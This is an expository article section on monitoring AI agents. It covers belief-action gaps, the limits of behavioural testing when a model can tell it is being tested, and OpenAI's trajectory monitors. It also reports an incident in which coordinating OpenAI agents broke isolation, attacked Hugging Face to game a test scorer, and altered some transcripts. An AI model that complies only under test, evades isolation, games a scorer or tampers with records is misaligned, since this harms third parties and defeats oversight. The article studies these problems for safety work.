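Okcu and colleagues also separate two reasons for a bad action. The agent may be unsure what state it is in, or it may choose badly given what it believes. Suppose reaching depot A is worth 2.20 more than reaching B, and a delivery robot is 80% sure that the left road leads to A. Turning left is worth 0.8 × 2.20 = 1.76 on average, and turning right 0.44. If the robot turns right, it loses 1.32 by acting against its own beliefs, and this loss is called the belief-action gap. Knowing for certain which road leads to A would be worth 2.20 − 1.76 = 0.44 more than turning left.

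In the maze, reasoning reduced the average belief-action gap from 0.467 to 0.268, even though the model's activations encoded its position less precisely when it reasoned. In three examples, the model correctly reported that a wall blocked its path and walked into it anyway. A goal-inference monitor that assumes the model acts competently might therefore assign the wall a high reward.

### When the agent can recognize a test

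More tests may not help if the agent behaves differently when tested. *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) models the agent's policy as depending on the interaction so far and on any signal correlated with being tested, such as the style of the prompts. Two hypotheses about the agent are indistinguishable if they assign the same probability to every possible test record. An agent that always follows the rules can be indistinguishable in this sense from one that follows them only when the signal indicates a test. Passing the tests then shows only that the agent is one of the many that would comply under test conditions.

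Suppose the operators think there is a 1% chance that their delivery robot prefers B whenever no inspector is present. If an inspector attends every test, the robot chooses A with probability 0.9 whether or not it has this preference, so the estimate is still 1% after a thousand tests.

The situation improves if the robot can't always recognize a test. If it overlooks the inspector on 5% of test trips, it chooses A with probability

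0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.86

Each trip then supplies only about 0.008 nats of evidence on average, so raising the odds against this robot a hundredfold takes about 575 test trips.

Santos-Grueiro trained a small language model to comply when the prompt openly announced a test and to behave differently when the prompt only implied one. This shows that such models can exist, but not how common they are. The behavior need not be strategic, since a model that has merely adapted to the style of its tests could behave the same way. Under Santos-Grueiro's argument, tests can still find many real faults, but there is a limit to what a clean result can prove. Santos-Grueiro concludes that removing the ambiguity in a clean result would take information from inside the model.

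The advantage of a runtime monitor over a test is that it watches the agent during real work. A monitor calibrated on the inspected trips would raise alarms when the robot switched to B after the inspectors left, whether the monitor inferred a goal or just counted turns.

### Judging a whole sequence of actions

Several ordinary actions can form an unusual sequence, as with the delivery robot's thirty right turns in a row. Suppose an office agent reads customer records in 20% of its runs and emails someone outside the company in 10%. If a monitor treats these events as independent, it gives a run with both a surprisal of ln 5 + ln 10 = 3.91 nats. If only one normal run in 1,000 includes both, the correct surprisal is ln 1,000 = 6.91 nats. But even the correct surprisal doesn't show whether the agent leaked the records or sent a customer an invoice.

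OpenAI encountered a similar problem in 2026 during internal use of a model designed to work alone for long periods. Earlier models usually stopped when they met a restriction, but this one often kept trying, and its steps, though each was acceptable, sometimes led to results nobody would have approved. OpenAI paused access and built a monitor that checks the whole trajectory as it develops for signs that the agent is overriding a user's instruction or a safety limit. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who can let the work continue if it was a false alarm.

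This monitor doesn't fit neatly into either kind. OpenAI wants it to consider what outcome an agent is working toward through a sequence of actions, which resembles goal inference. But it compares that outcome with limits people stated, so it doesn't need a reward function or the assumption that the agent maximizes one. It can flag an agent that crosses a limit, whether by accident or for a purpose.

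The published evidence for the monitor is thin. OpenAI replayed a small set of past cases with the new safeguards, which caught considerably more of the unwanted actions. Reviewers judged the missed actions to be low severity. The agent didn't always repeat its earlier behavior in the replays, and OpenAI published no detection or false alarm rates. The company says it is still reducing unnecessary interruptions.

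AI News' *OpenAI uses GPT-5.4 to monitor AI agents, revealing misalignment risks* describes another OpenAI system, in which a language model reads each complete session and checks whether the actions matched the user's intent. The model assigns a severity level within 30 minutes of the session's end. These reviews are useful for finding patterns and improving later models, but they come too late to stop an action during the session.

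### Actions and motives in the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. METR, which evaluates AI systems, sent two staff members to OpenAI with a researcher from Redwood Research. Their findings appear in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

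The agents' behavior was plainly abnormal. OpenAI had meant to isolate them from each other, but within a few hours of the first message on a shared message board, more than 50 agents had found the board and sent over a thousand messages. In total, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files there, and about 700 of them went on to join the attack. If isolated agents normally exchange no messages, a behavior-level monitor can flag the first few as anomalous without inferring the agents' motives.

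Determining the attack's purpose took much more work. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and an estimated $400,000 in computing credits studying the messages and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning. Many of the agents had received tasks that were impossible to solve as intended and looked for another way to get a passing score. METR concluded that the attack seemed to be mainly an attempt to understand how the automated scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers.

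The attack by itself would fit either motive. According to METR, the agents wrongly believed that the scorer would check how they had obtained their answers. Some apparently kept working even though they already had answers that would have passed. A simple goal-inference monitor built on the assumption that the agents understood the scoring might have wrongly inferred that they weren't trying to pass.

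The goal "pass my own task" doesn't explain everything the agents did. Some risked failing their own task by taking part in experiments to gather information for the group. One agent acted as a coordinator, and 9 of 30 randomly selected runs had received assignments that traced back to it. Like the delivery robot that copies a driver, an agent that carries out a coordinator's plan may change its behavior when the coordinator does. METR also describes an agent that judged the activity malicious and declined to take part.

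METR acknowledges that its researchers delegated much of the reading to AI systems that were often unreliable, and that its data omitted a small fraction of the activity. Agents had also altered small parts of about 7% of the transcripts. The broad findings about messages and participants are probably more reliable than the account of motive, which depends more on how readers interpreted individual passages.

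METR wants such investigations to examine whether an agent would have gone further under different circumstances, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. This is a sensible way to test any claim about an agent's purpose. Giving the agents a full description of the scorer should have removed most of their reason to attack if they mainly wanted to understand it, but should have made much less difference if they wanted the answers.

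### What written reasoning adds

Written reasoning can show which of several possible motives led to an action, as it did in METR's investigation. It can also reveal false beliefs that a goal-inference method would otherwise misclassify as strange preferences. A monitor can often read the reasoning before the agent acts.

The agent's written reasoning also influences its actions. When Okcu and colleagues gave their maze agent the beginning of its reasoning from a different decision, it usually favored the action that went with that reasoning. That action had a probability of 0.60 to 0.67, compared with 0.13 to 0.17 for the action the agent had originally chosen in its current situation.

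But the text is an incomplete account of how the agent decides. Okcu and colleagues interrupted the reasoning at many points, forced an immediate choice each time, and found that the agent's preferred action typically became stable about halfway through. In cases where the agent eventually stated its decision, its preference had nearly always settled earlier, typically 523 tokens before the statement. A monitor that waits for the agent to announce a decision may therefore flag a problem later than necessary. Reasons that appear after the preference has settled may also have played little part in forming it.

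Correct reasoning doesn't guarantee a correct action. In 161 cases, the agent's preference changed from one of the best moves to a worse one. In 66 of them, it correctly answered six questions about its current state both before and after the change. Checking the reasoning for factual errors would have missed those 66 cases.

Readers of an agent's reasoning can allow for its unreliability when they infer a motive. Suppose two motives are equally likely, and the reasoning would mention the scorer in 80% of runs under the first motive and 20% under the second. A mention raises the first motive's probability from 50% to 80%. Now suppose half of all transcripts are uninformative and mention the scorer 50% of the time under either motive. The overall rates become 65% and 35%, so a mention raises the first motive's probability only to 65%.

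The agents on the message board read each other's explanations, so hundreds of similar passages could partly be copies of one agent's idea. Their agreement therefore doesn't settle the matter, as it normally would if the transcripts were independent.
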